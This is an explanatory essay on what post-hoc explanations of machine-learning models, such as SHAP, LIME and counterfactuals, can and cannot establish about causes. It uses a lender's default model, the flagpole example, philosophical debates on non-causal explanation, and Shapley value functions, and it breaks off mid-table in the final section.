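# What post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models can and cannot claim about causes

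## Explaining a model and explaining the world

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes in facts about a new case, such as a loan applicant's income and repayment history, and returns a prediction, such as a 12% probability of default. Many accurate models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have built tools that probe a trained model and describe how its predictions depend on its inputs. These descriptions are called post-hoc explanations because a separate method produces them after training.

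People who read such an explanation usually care about more than the model. A doctor wants to know what would lower a patient's risk of a stroke, and an applicant refused by a bank may want to know whether it treated her fairly. An explanation can describe the model correctly without answering either question.

### Why a model uses the features it does

Training starts from a table of past cases. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) explains that each row pairs a list of input values with a label, and a learning algorithm searches for a function whose outputs are as close as possible to the labels. The inputs, called features, are recorded quantities, such as the income entered on a form, which may differ from the person's actual income. The label records the outcome, which is what happened in the world, while the prediction is what the model returns. For example, a model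 may predict a 12% risk of default for a borrower, who will then either repay or default.

In their machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) measure prediction errors with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each mismatch between prediction and outcome. The best model has the lowest average loss over the population. One of their examples is predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail whose sex is hard to tell from its shell. If the number of rings on the shell is the only input, the best rule is to predict "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The rule makes many mistakes, and a ninth ring does not cause a snail to be female. It is still the best rule, because the loss depends only on how often prediction and outcome match.

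A feature can help predict an outcome because it is a cause of that outcome, as losing a job is a cause of default. It can also be an effect of the outcome, as when a cough helps predict pneumonia because the infection produces the cough. A third possibility is that the feature is a proxy, which is correlated with a cause but is not one itself.

Credit scoring uses many proxies. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships first and collects payment later, so each sale is in effect a short loan. The type of phone a customer used predicted payment. The gap in default rates between iOS and Android users was as large as the gap between customers with a median credit-bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default. Given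 one customer who paid and one who defaulted, a model using only data of this kind could identify the defaulter 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau's score.

Berg and colleagues treat the phone as a proxy for income, because earlier research had found that owning an iOS device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. That seems right, and it means that a customer who buys an iPhone to look creditworthy gets a better score even though the purchase leaves them with less money.

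### What the explanation tools return

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez recommends first deciding what needs explaining. Local methods aim to explain a single prediction, while global methods aim to explain the whole function that the model computes. An applicant who asks why she was refused wants a local explanation, and two families of local methods are widely used.

A feature attribution divides the difference between one prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction, among the features. The most common version, SHAP, averages what a feature adds over all the orders in which features could enter the calculation. Another, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

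A counterfactual explanation gives an input, as close as possible to the real one, for which the model would have returned a different result. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, give the example of a bank that tells a refused applicant he would have got the loan with a salary £5,000 higher and two pets.

Both families describe how features lead to a model's prediction, but many readers take them to describe how features lead to the outcome itself. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% used the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. This mistake is easy to make because people use the same word, such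 as "churn" or "default", for both the model's output and the event it predicts.

### The flagpole and its shadow

An old example from the philosophy of explanation shows the difference between explaining a model and explaining the world. Suppose a program calculates a flagpole's height by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At 45 degrees the tangent is 1, so a 10-metre shadow gives a height of 10 metres. If the shadow length entered is changed to 12 metres and the angle stays the same, the program returns 12 metres.

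The program returned 10 because the entries were a 10-metre shadow and a sun angle of 45 degrees, and it would have returned a larger number if the shadow entered had been longer. That is a good explanation of the output. (Philosophers dispute whether the entries cause the output or whether the link is purely mathematical, but the output depends on the entries either way.) However, this explanation does not tell us why the pole is 10 metres tall. Somebody made it that height, and the shadow is as long as it is because of the pole and the sun.

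Changing the shadow does not make the pole taller. The shadow will reach 12 metres when the sun has sunk to about 40 degrees, but the pole will be the same height as before. Given the new shadow length and the new angle, the program will again return 10. It returned 12 when the shadow length was increased and the sun's angle was left unchanged. Those inputs describe a different, taller pole, not something a person could do to this pole by changing its shadow.

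No error in the program causes this. Its answers are exact on level ground, and a model trained on a few thousand measured poles would learn much the same function. An explanation tool that attributed a large share of the prediction to the shadow would be describing that function correctly.

Oh and Jin (2026) turn this into a general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness, or how correctly it describes the model's behavior, by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not show how it does so. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, provided that something outside the model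 supports it, such as established theory or an experiment.

### Observing and acting

A pole clearly causes its shadow, but the direction of causation is less obvious with heart disease or default. Hardt and Recht begin by distinguishing observation from action. Accident records can show whether 16-year-old drivers have more accidents than 18-year-olds. It is harder to tell whether raising the driving age by two years would reduce deaths, because the 18-year-olds' better record may come from driving experience, which people who start at 18 under the new law would not have.

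An intervention, in the technical sense, is a change that sets one variable from outside and affects others only through that variable. Buijsman quotes four conditions from the philosopher James Woodward. The intervention must cause the variable to take its value, override whatever normally determines that value, and have no effect on the outcome except through the variable. It must also be statistically independent of causes that reach the outcome by other routes. A coin toss that determines who gets a drug comes close to meeting all four conditions, but a patient's own choice to take the drug does not, since people who choose treatment may also eat better or see a doctor sooner.

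That last problem is confounding. A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, and it makes the two vary together even when neither affects the other. Hardt and Recht mention hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women against cardiovascular disease until researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder.

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit in a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how the variable's causes and an independent random term produce it. Hardt and Recht give the example of an invented population in which half the people exercise, and none of those is overweight or has heart disease. Among the rest, one in three is overweight and one in three has heart disease, independently of each other. In the model's diagram, one arrow runs from exercise, the confounder, to overweight and another runs from exercise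 to heart disease, but no arrow connects overweight and heart disease.

In this population, one person in six has heart disease. Among overweight people, the rate is one in three, because none of them exercise. To find the effect of weight itself, we intervene in the structural causal model by replacing the equation for weight with "everyone is overweight" and leaving the other equations unchanged. The rate of heart disease stays at one in six.

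The best predictive model trained on these people with weight as its only input predicts a risk of 33% for overweight people and about 13% for everyone else. A tool that reports this difference of 20 percentage points is faithful to the model, but a doctor who therefore tells patients to lose weight will not improve their heart health. If the modeller adds exercise as a second input, the best model for the same population does not use weight at all.

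Observing a condition and imposing it sometimes give the same result. In a second invented population, Hardt and Recht reverse one arrow in the causal diagram, so that being overweight leads some people to exercise. The risk is then one in six whether we observe that someone is overweight or make them overweight. Choosing between the diagrams requires a judgement about the world, and Hardt and Recht say that data alone cannot verify such judgements.

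The problem is worse in real models, which have many features. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's risk of a stroke within five years from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. Even if its prediction of 15% is exactly right, they argue, it would be foolish to plan lifestyle changes around the importance scores that LIME gives those features. Changing one feature in reality may well change the others, and a score may reflect a spurious correlation.

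### Four claims about one refusal

The furniture shop did not let customers pay by invoice if their predicted default rate was above 10%. A hypothetical lender uses the same cut-off. Its model gives an applicant a predicted default risk of 12%, and the lender turns her down. She applied from an Android phone, and phone type is one of the model's features. People discussing her case could make four different kinds of claim.

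| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | "With an iPhone entered and everything else unchanged, the model would have given her 9% and she would have got the loan." | A run of the model on the changed input |
| Association | "She belongs to a group, Android users, that defaults more often than iPhone users." | Outcome records from a sample that represents the population |
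| Causal | "If she switched to an iPhone, she would be less likely to default." | An experiment, or observational data plus causal assumptions that one can defend |
| Justification | "The lender was right to refuse her." | A legal, ethical or other standard, and facts showing that the refusal meets it |

The first two claims can easily be true while the third is false, as is probably the case with the phone. Post-hoc explanations give direct evidence only about the first kind of claim, and they do not support every claim of that kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects misstatements from published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of the feature's attribution. This claim is only about the model, but an attribution does not support it, because an attribution is a share relative to a baseline, not a rate of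 change. Another misstatement is that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* requires a separate, explicit causal model for a claim like that.

A lender's model differs from the flagpole program in that the lender acts on it. Tull and colleagues point out that the model is by definition how the bank decides, so its dependences are correct about who gets a loan, though they may be quite wrong about who defaults. The applicant who acquires two pets to satisfy the model may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

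Claims about association need a different kind of care, because they hold for a particular population and can reverse within its subgroups. Hardt and Recht discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and roughly 35% of female applicants were admitted. In four of the six largest departments, however, women were admitted at a higher rate than men. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Neither set of figures is enough to determine whether the university discriminated. That depends partly on how qualified the applicants were, which the data did not record, and on why women stayed away from certain departments.

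Questions of that last sort are about justification, which is easy to confuse with the rest because "explanation" can refer to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that in ordinary English explaining a decision can mean justifying it, whereas theories of scientific explanation are about why things happen. An applicant who asks a lender to explain itself may want either. A full account of how the model arrived at 12% would tell her how the refusal came about. She could accept every number in it and still object that the make of a phone is not a decent reason to deny somebody credit, because that is a question about what lenders may do.

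## Whether dependence without causation can explain

Suppose the lender reruns the refused applicant's form with "iPhone" in place of "Android", and the predicted risk of default falls from 12% to 9%. Some philosophers think the phone entry literally caused the higher figure, because a computer is a physical machine and different entries make it behave differently. Others think "caused" is just a loose way of describing a piece of mathematics. The dispute matters because, on many accounts, explaining something means citing its causes. If those accounts are right and a model contains no causes, explanation tools do not explain its predictions.

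### A model as a mathematical object

Buijsman argues that models do not contain causes. Training fits a function to past cases, so a trained model is a function, or something close to one, and functions do not cause their values. For example, squaring 3 gives 9, but the 3 does not cause the 9.

Buijsman also draws an argument from the philosophy of software. The same program can run on many computers, and any of them can run it wrongly. Suppose the lender keeps its model on two servers, and for one applicant the first returns 8% but a faulty memory chip makes the second return 40%. We would say that the second server got the model's answer wrong, which makes sense only if the model is something other than what the servers physically do. Buijsman concludes that a model is an abstract specification that people design and computers carry out. A computer gives the same answers as the model as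 long as it has no bugs or malfunctions, and he takes the need for that condition to show that the two are different.

The output still depends on the input. According to Woodward, we explain something by showing how it would have been different if other things had been different. Buijsman keeps that idea but drops the requirement that the dependence be causal. Saying that the model would have returned 9% if an iPhone had been entered answers a what-if question about the prediction, so it helps to explain the prediction.

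People can also ask what-if questions about a model's internal parameters and training data. Buijsman gives the example of facial recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. The training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and developers greatly reduced the gap by making the data more representative. This explains why the gap was so large, which nobody could have learned just by feeding more faces to the finished model.

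### Interventions without causes

Woodward's four conditions on an intervention all rely on the notion of a cause. Buijsman removes that notion and checks what remains of each condition. In the table, I is the intervention, X is the variable it changes (the phone entry), and Y is the variable that may change as a result (the prediction).

| Woodward's condition | What remains without "cause" | On the loan form |
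|---|---|---|
| I causes X | X has a different value in the case we are considering | The form reads "iPhone" |
| I overrides all other causes of X | X no longer depends on anything else | The entry no longer depends on which phone she used |
| I affects Y only through X | Y changes only by way of X | The new entry reaches the prediction only through the model's function |
| I is statistically independent of causes of Y that bypass X | The change in X does not come with changes elsewhere | Her income and all other entries stay the same |

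The first condition loses the most content, since we can consider an abstract function's value at another point without doing anything to the function. The other three keep nearly all their content, and Buijsman concludes that changes to a model meet every condition except the presence of causal relations.

Changes to a model's inputs meet these conditions far more easily than changes in the world do. Someone who buys an iPhone has less money afterwards, which may affect whether they repay, independently of the phone. Changing a word on a form costs no money and leaves every other entry unchanged. But the fourth condition can fail inside a lender's software. If the software also uses the phone type to fill in a second feature, such as the price of the device, an employee who wants to test the phone entry has to decide whether the price should change with it.

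This result also makes sense of explanation tools that apply structural causal models to trained networks, even though the equations in these models were developed to describe causes. Buijsman argues that the equations only specify which variables depend on which others, and that the dependence need not be causal. The philosophers Baron, Colyvan and Ripley had already used structural equations in this way in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), to work out what difference a mathematical fact makes to a physical one.

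### Strawberries and bridges

The idea that something can explain without being a cause is older than explainable AI. A standard example is a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3, not because of her technique or the laws of physics.

Some philosophers, including Marc Lange, think this explanation works by showing that her failure was unavoidable whatever the physical details. Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, disagree. They think it works because it also tells us what her success depends on. She could have managed with two strawberries fewer or one more. To test this, they imagine someone who knows that an attempt with 23 must fail but not what number would have worked. It is not clear that this person has an explanation. If the person also learns that 24 would have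 worked, they have a very thin one. The physical details are equally irrelevant in both cases, so the information about dependence must make the difference.

This thought experiment is hard to carry out, because anyone who understands why 23 is not divisible by 3 also knows that 24 is. The experiment is much easier with an opaque model. An applicant who hears only that the model was mathematically bound to return 12% for her form knows nothing about why it did. She starts to learn why when she hears which entries would have changed the figure. This seems good evidence for Jansson and Saatsi's view, at least for explanations of models.

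The bridges of Königsberg are another of their examples. In the 18th century nobody could make a round tour of the town that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Such a tour uses two bridges for every visit to a piece of land, one to arrive and one to leave, so each piece of land needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg four had an odd number. Demolishing the right bridges would have made a tour possible, but it would not have caused this as a separate, later event, because removing the bridges and making a tour possible would have been the same event. Jansson and Saatsi reply that explanations connect variables, such as the layout of the bridges and the possibility of a tour, and that two variables can describe different aspects of one event.

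Woodward mentioned in 2003 that his theory might extend to cases like these, and returned to the idea in 2018. Jäntgen (2021), in *Facing asymmetry*, states the simplest form of the extended theory, which is that X explains Y if and only if Y would be different if X were changed. Alexander Reutlinger and other philosophers defend a theory of this type. One attraction is that a single theory covers both causal and non-causal explanations.

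Mathematics creates a difficulty for the theory because mathematical truths could not have been false. It is unclear, for example, what it means to ask what would have followed if two plus two had been five. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2020) extends the theory to explanations of one mathematical fact by another, and allows "impossible worlds" in which mathematical truths are false. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* contains the objection that if we change a fact about numbers, we are no longer talking about the natural numbers. Kuorikoski doubts that such counterfactuals have clear truth conditions, and argues that there are no mathematical explanations at all. He thinks apparent ones are either very abstract descriptions of mechanisms or new ways of describing what we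 wanted to explain.

Most explanations of models do not depend on this debate. When the employee enters "iPhone", only the function's input changes, so the 9% is the result of an ordinary calculation that does not require any mathematical truth to be false.

Explanations of general facts about models can involve impossible worlds. Buijsman discusses a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about tests that estimate a person's risk of carrying a disease. If more women than men are carriers, any such test must have at least one of three defects. Its estimates may be systematically too high or too low for one sex, higher on average for one sex among healthy people, or higher on average for one sex among carriers. To explain this trade-off, he suggests that things would presumably have been different without the constraint that the theorem describes, but a world without that constraint is impossible.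 A simpler explanation is that the conflict arises because women and men carry the disease at different rates. If the rates were equal, a test could avoid all three defects. Equal rates are a possible supposition, like one more strawberry.

### The problem of direction

Explanation usually runs in one direction, even when dependence runs in both. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit shows 68 because someone entered 20. If they had entered 25, it would have shown 77, and if it had shown 77, the entry would have been 25. But the number on the screen does not explain what the person typed. Similarly, a flagpole's height helps explain the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not explain the flagpole's height.

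Under Woodward's causal theory, the entry does not depend on the display in the way explanation requires, because the entry would stay at 20 if we stuck a label reading "77" over the screen. A theory without causes cannot appeal to this experiment. Lange (2019), in *Asymmetries as a Challenge to Counterfactual Accounts of Non-Causal Explanation*, argues that several theories, including Woodward's 2018 proposal, lack an adequate replacement for it.

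To tell which of two facts explains the other, Jansson and Saatsi propose looking at which one fixes the other. Having 23 strawberries fixes the fact that the mother cannot divide them equally among three children. Her failure to divide them equally does not fix the number at 23, since she might have had 22 or 25. So the number explains the failure, not the other way round. Baron and colleagues make a similar point about what-if statements that run backwards. A different result could usually have come about in many ways, so no single statement about how it would have come about is true.

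Buijsman reports two of Lange's objections. The first is that backward statements can be fairly definite once we know enough about the situation. For example, a window broke because somebody threw a stone at it. If the window had not broken, then most likely nobody threw the stone, since that requires fewer changes than the glass being bulletproof. The second is that the strawberry case becomes reversible if we describe the result more fully. If three children got seven strawberries each and two were left over, there must have been 23.

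According to Buijsman, machine learning makes the problem worse because some software is designed to answer these questions in reverse, from output to input. A counterfactual search method starts with a desired output, such as a risk of 9%, and looks for the closest input that produces it. Once a programmer has decided how to measure closeness, the method returns a single answer. "If the model had returned 9%, the phone entry would have been 'iPhone'" then seems as definite as the forward version. Attackers can sometimes go back further and work out which data a model was trained on.

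These search methods undermine the claim that backward what-if statements have no definite answer, but they may not affect Jansson and Saatsi's test, which is whether the actual output fixes the actual input. For most models it does not. Thousands of different forms could produce a risk of 12%. A search method needs the applicant's form as a starting point, because the new input must be close to it, so the method does not recover her form from the risk figure.

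The test still fails when each output comes from exactly one input, as with the temperature converter. Jäntgen reaches a similar conclusion about mathematical explanations in general. Where many values of X give the same Y, the dependence has a direction, but where the values match one to one, her theory implies that X and Y explain each other, and she suggests accepting this. That may be reasonable for two quantities in an equation, but it is hard to accept for the converter, because we know that a person typed 20 and the program produced 68.

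### Whether the order of execution brings causes back

Buijsman answers the problem by appealing to the order in which software runs. Training needs data before it can produce a model, and the model needs an input before it can produce an output. Overwriting the output while the program is running does not change the input. This gives the explanation a direction even for the temperature converter.

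The reply works, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that models are functions, because functions, unlike procedures, have no steps. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same function whether a program multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32 or looks up the answer in a table. Buijsman therefore has to rely on his other argument, that a model is a piece of software. He accepts this, and remarks that algorithms differ from most mathematical objects because they are step-by-step procedures.

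Buijsman gives two reasons why the order of the steps matters. The first is that the order is part of the specification, because the instructions define the output in terms of the input and would do so even if nobody ever ran the program. The second is that on any real computer the earlier steps cause the later ones, so we can "rely on the asymmetry of causation in these concrete implementations". If we accept the second reason, causation is no longer part of what the explanation describes, but it is still why the explanation runs from input to output and not the other way.

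The first answer avoids causes, but it makes the direction depend on which program someone writes. Another programmer could write a converter from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the same pairs of numbers would have the opposite direction. This matters little for the lender, whose staff always enter a form and read off a risk. But it suggests that the direction comes from how people use the model, which is a fact about the world and arguably a causal one.

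The reply also does not cover general results like the one about disease tests, because they do not describe a procedure in which one step precedes another. Buijsman accepts that their direction must have some other source. Wayne's *Explanatory asymmetry in non-causal explanation* (2021), for example, appeals to the theoretical context in which someone offers an explanation. Philosophers have not settled the question.

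### The running model as a causal process

On the rival view, a model's computation is a causal process. In a 2021 paper, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher discuss a neural network that classifies mammograms. They describe feeding an image into the network, and the operations of each layer, as causal processes, and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. These processes lead to the classification, so citing them can explain it, just as citing causes can explain any other event. Watson and Floridi, also in 2021, and Buijsman himself, in 2022, used a causal version of Woodward's theory to say what explanations of models are.

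Erasmus and his co-authors add that complexity does not prevent explanation. If we replace one law in an explanation with fifty more detailed laws that together imply it, the result is harder to follow but still an explanation. They conclude that even a very large network is explainable, because its classification of an image can be deduced from a list of all its weights and connections and the image's input values.

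Páez replies that this conclusion is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes themselves, known or unknown, because every event that has causes is then explainable. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of how the output came about. He gives two reasons for calling it false. The stronger one is that each input passes through many nonlinear steps, in which the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so even a complete list of weights would not show a person how the inputs relate to the output. This is convincing, and it is why people use post-hoc tools.

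His other reason is that we cannot verify which weights a network is using, because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. But this only means that nobody can work out the weights from the training data, and the lender does not need to, since it has them stored in a file. The objection applies to an outsider who can only submit forms and see the results.

Whether we need a causal explanation depends on what we want to explain. Buijsman says that we want to understand the function, not the physical processes that compute it, and he is usually right. An applicant who asks why she got 12% does not want to hear about voltages. But the applicant whose form went to the faulty server was turned down because of a broken chip. The model's value for him is 8%, below the lender's cut-off of 10%. A SHAP analysis of the model would correctly explain the 8%, but nobody acted on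 that prediction. To explain his refusal, we need the causal history of the number that the server returned.

When the hardware works, the two views are much closer than they first appear. Jansson and Saatsi point out that causal explanations are abstract too. For example, a pendulum's period is about 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula explains why a given pendulum has a period of two seconds, but it leaves out what the cord is made of and why things fall. They think this explanation differs only in degree from the one about bridges. Similarly, "the model returned 12% because the form said 'Android'" could be a causal explanation of a computer's behavior that leaves out nearly everything about the computer.

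### Changing the inside of a network

Researchers can also run a network on a case, overwrite the value of an internal unit and let the calculation continue. This is a standard technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

Suppose the lender's network has two internal units, A and B. Both are 0 when the phone entry on the form is "Android" and 1 when it is "iPhone". The predicted risk, in percent, is 12 − 3A, and nothing later in the network uses B. In the lender's records, both units are perfectly correlated with the prediction, so an analyst who only observes the network could not tell which one affects it. The analyst can find out by leaving "Android" on the form and overwriting one unit at a time. Setting A to 1 lowers the risk to 9%, while setting B to 1 leaves it at 12%. The phone entry is a common cause of B and the prediction, just as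 exercise can be a common cause of low weight and a healthy heart.

Causal methods are useful inside a model, whatever one decides about the word "cause", and they work unusually well there. An analyst with full access can see every connection, change any unit and repeat the same case as often as necessary, which is impossible with patients or borrowers. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of "exact causal discovery". He sees scale as the difficulty, since nobody can follow billions of units and researchers have to group them into larger parts that people can understand.

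The experiment on A shows how the network arrives at its prediction, but not what A represents. An analyst might call A the "wealth unit" because iPhone owners tend to earn more, but setting A to 1 does not change anyone's wealth. The experiment also does not show that wealth prevents default. The analyst has found a cause of the prediction, and would have found the same one even if the lender had trained the network on completely wrong records.

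### Karimi's theorems

Karimi, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, makes the much stronger claim that having the structural causal model that governs a system is both necessary and sufficient for explaining it. He offers two theorems to show this. The many methods in explainable AI often disagree, and many researchers blame this on the lack of a correct answer to compare them with. Karimi thinks the structural causal model provides one.

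He first sorts the questions people ask into six types. Definition 4.1 states what counts as an "accurate and complete" answer to each. An answer must exactly match the true causal model's predictions.

| Question | What must match the true causal model |
|---|---|
| Q1. What explains how the data are distributed? | The distribution of the observed variables |
| Q2. What underlying factors produce the data? | The factors that generate the variables |
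| Q3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | The effects of interventions on the inputs |
| Q4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | The causal structure of those mechanisms |
| Q5. Why did the model make this decision for this input? | The counterfactual result for this particular case |
| Q6. Why would a different input have led to a different decision? | The counterfactual result for this particular case |

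Karimi writes M for a structural causal model, which includes the probabilities of U, the random terms in its equations. According to Theorem 4.2, if M is the true causal model and standard assumptions hold, such as no causal loops and no unmeasured confounders, full access to M is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely. In the proof, the equations and probabilities determine how the data are distributed, which answers Q1 and Q2. Following the equations from input to output answers Q3 and Q4. To answer Q5 and Q6, one works out which values of U fit the actual case, changes the input and recalculates the output.

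Theorem 4.4 is the necessity claim. Any causal model that differs from M in at least one equation or in its probabilities for U fails to answer at least one of the six questions accurately and completely. The theorem relies on Assumption 4.3, that any two different causal models in the class under consideration disagree on at least one of the questions.

Both theorems follow almost immediately from the definition. Let Q(M) be the answer to question Q obtained from the true model M. By Definition 4.1, an answer is correct if and only if it equals Q(M), so Theorem 4.2 amounts to saying that Q(M) equals Q(M). For Theorem 4.4, let N be a different model. By Assumption 4.3, Q(N) differs from Q(M) for some question Q, so Q(N) is incorrect by definition. Someone who doubts that explanations have to match a causal model would reject Definition 4.1, and neither theorem gives them a reason to accept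 it.

The assumption can also fail. Suppose one causal model sets a variable X equal to the result of a fair coin toss U, which is 0 or 1, and another sets X equal to 1 − U. X is 1 equally often in both models, and changing X would have the same effect in both. None of the six questions distinguishes the models, unless we take Q2 to be about which way up the coin landed.

Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems define an ideal. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor possible in principle. We rarely have that predictor, but real ones approximate it. The comparison helps describe his aim, but we can define a predictor's error without mentioning the Bayes classifier, by counting how often its predictions are wrong, and then prove that no predictor makes fewer errors on average than the Bayes classifier does. Karimi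 has no separate measure of how good an explanation is, so he cannot prove that the true causal model gives the best ones.

The necessity theorem implies only that no false causal model can answer all six questions, not that each question requires the true one. The lender can answer "What would the model have returned for an iPhone?" by running the model, even without knowing anything about why people default.

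### Which causal model is the true one

Another problem is what M refers to. Karimi writes in a footnote that the predictive model is distinct from M, the causal model of the world, and Theorem 4.2 is about the process that generated the data. Elsewhere he says that Q3 and Q4 are about the predictive model's own causal structure, in which the layers of a network are the variables. These are different causal models, since income may affect default in the first, while in the second the number entered for income affects the predictive model's output.

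The proof of Theorem 4.4 conflates the real-world outcome with the model's prediction. To show that Q3 needs causal knowledge, Karimi argues that without it we could only estimate how outputs vary with inputs in observed data, where a hidden confounder or reverse causation might mislead us. That is true if the output is whether a borrower defaults, but not if it is the model's prediction, because anyone with access to the model can enter any inputs they like and see what it predicts. No confounder can interfere, since the prediction depends only on those inputs.

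One could repair the argument by building a single causal model that contains both systems. It would include the applicant's real phone and income, the entries on her form, the prediction, the lender's decision and whether she eventually repays. All six questions would then be about parts of one model, but some parts are harder to obtain than others. The lender already has an exact copy of the part that leads from the form to the prediction. It lacks the part that leads from the applicant's circumstances to repayment, which it would need for Q1 and Q2. For Q6, the parts it would need depend on what "a different input" means. Changing the word on the form involves only the predictive model, but buying a different phone also involves the applicant's circumstances.

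Karimi partly concedes this in discussing practice. He says that explanations based on correlations may be good enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies, but that people need more causal knowledge when they want to intervene. This view is more plausible than the theorems, and Buijsman could agree with it.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests classifying explanations by what they explain as well as by what they use to explain it. The disagreement about causes is then narrower than it looks, because everyone involved is explaining a prediction. For Buijsman, the phone entry explains a value of a function. For Erasmus and his co-authors, it would explain an event in a computer. Karimi, when he discusses the predictive model's own structure, is also talking about what produces its output. The causal process in the mammogram example begins with an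 image and ends with a classification, and for that image the network would go through the same steps whether or not the woman had cancer.

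## Measuring how a prediction depends on each input

The lender's employee changed only the phone entry on the refused applicant's form and got a prediction of 9%. Suppose the form also records the price of her phone. If the employee raises the price to match an iPhone's, the prediction might be 8%.

The 9% shows the effect of the phone entry by itself, but it comes from a form that lists an iPhone at the price of a cheap Android phone, and the training data may contain no such case. The 8% also includes the effect of another entry that usually changes with the phone. Both figures describe the model correctly, but changing a model's input is not an intervention in the world, as *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

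Every summary of how a model depends on its inputs involves a choice like this, including partial dependence plots, which average such reruns over many cases. The choice matters most for feature attributions, because they need predictions for partly blank forms.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Researchers in explainable AI apply his method by treating the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings.

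If the employee fills in the applicant's form one entry at a time, the prediction starts at the average for all applicants, say 6%, because that is the best available prediction for a blank form. Each entry then moves the prediction up or down until the complete form gives 12%. The size of each change depends on what the form already contains. For example, the price of a phone may add little once the form shows its make. An entry's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders of filling in the form.

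The share φᵢ of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features without i, and s is the size of S. The sum runs over all such sets. The value function, v, gives the prediction when we know only the features in a set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when we learn feature i after learning those in S.

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The features before i can be arranged in s! ways and those after it in (n − s − 1)! ways, so this happens in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders. With three features, for example, i comes first in a third of the orders, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3.

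The shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline, which here is 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points. Two features that always make the same change to v get equal shares, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. If we add two value functions, each feature's share for the combined function is the sum of its shares for the two. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this proof applies only after somebody has chosen v, so it gives little reason to trust SHAP, although people often cite it as one. They describe several ways to define v for the same model, and these give very different shares.

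An exact calculation is also hard in practice because it needs v for every set of features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Software usually samples some of the orders instead, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### Filling in the blanks

Most models need a value for every feature. To calculate v(S), the software keeps the applicant's values for the features in S, fills in the others many times and averages the predictions. The table shows the three main ways to fill them in. In it, f is the model, xₛ is the applicant's values for the features in S, and Xᵣ is the remaining features, which vary at random.

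| Value function | Where the missing values come from | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | People drawn at random, whatever their values for the features in S | Average of f(xₛ, Xᵣ) |
| Conditional | People who share the applicant's values for the features in S | Average of f(xₛ, Xᵣ), given that Xₛ = xₛ |
| Causal | The values people would have if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values | Average of f(xₛ, Xᵣ), given do(Xₛ = xₛ) |

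The "do" in the last row means an intervention on the real features. Suppose the form shows an Android phone but not its price. The marginal method sometimes fills in the price of a new iPhone, but the conditional method uses only prices that Android users paid. The causal method requires us to decide first whether the make of a phone affects its price.

Confusingly, many papers call marginal values "interventional", because entering a value on a form is an intervention on the model's inputs, and call conditional values "observational". The two kinds of value are equal when the features are statistically independent, but features such as age, income and account balance rarely are.

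### An input that the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example. A model has two features that are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. Suppose we want to explain its prediction when both features are 1. The prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, so we have a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

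The table gives v for every set of known features. Its causal columns use the value function that Heskes, Claassen and colleagues proposed in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020).

| What we know | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, if the second feature causes the first | Causal, if the first causes the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
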